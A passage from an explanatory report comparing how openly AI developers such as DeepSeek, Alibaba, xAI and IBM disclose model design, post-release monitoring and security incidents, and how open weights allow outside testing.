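| Monitoring after release | 0% | 0% | 57% | 71% | 43% |

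DeepSeek and Alibaba disclose much more about their models' design than the three American companies do, but less about what happens after release. The last row includes whether a company has a public procedure for reporting security incidents and misuse. DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI got no points there. A short list of incidents at any of these three companies is therefore weak evidence that little has gone wrong.

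Open weights make up for some of this lack of disclosure, because outsiders can test the model without the developer's help, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Gray Swan could likewise include open-weight models in its tracker, and *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that they did worst. But testing a model's weights doesn't show how the company secures its servers, so no test of DeepSeek's weights would have revealed the exposed database.

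The two kinds of openness also protect different customers. Those who run a downloaded model mainly need someone to have tested it, while those who use the developer's website have to rely on what the company reports about its own security. A developer can offer both, as IBM did when it released its model's weights and still earned every point for disclosing risks and for monitoring after release.
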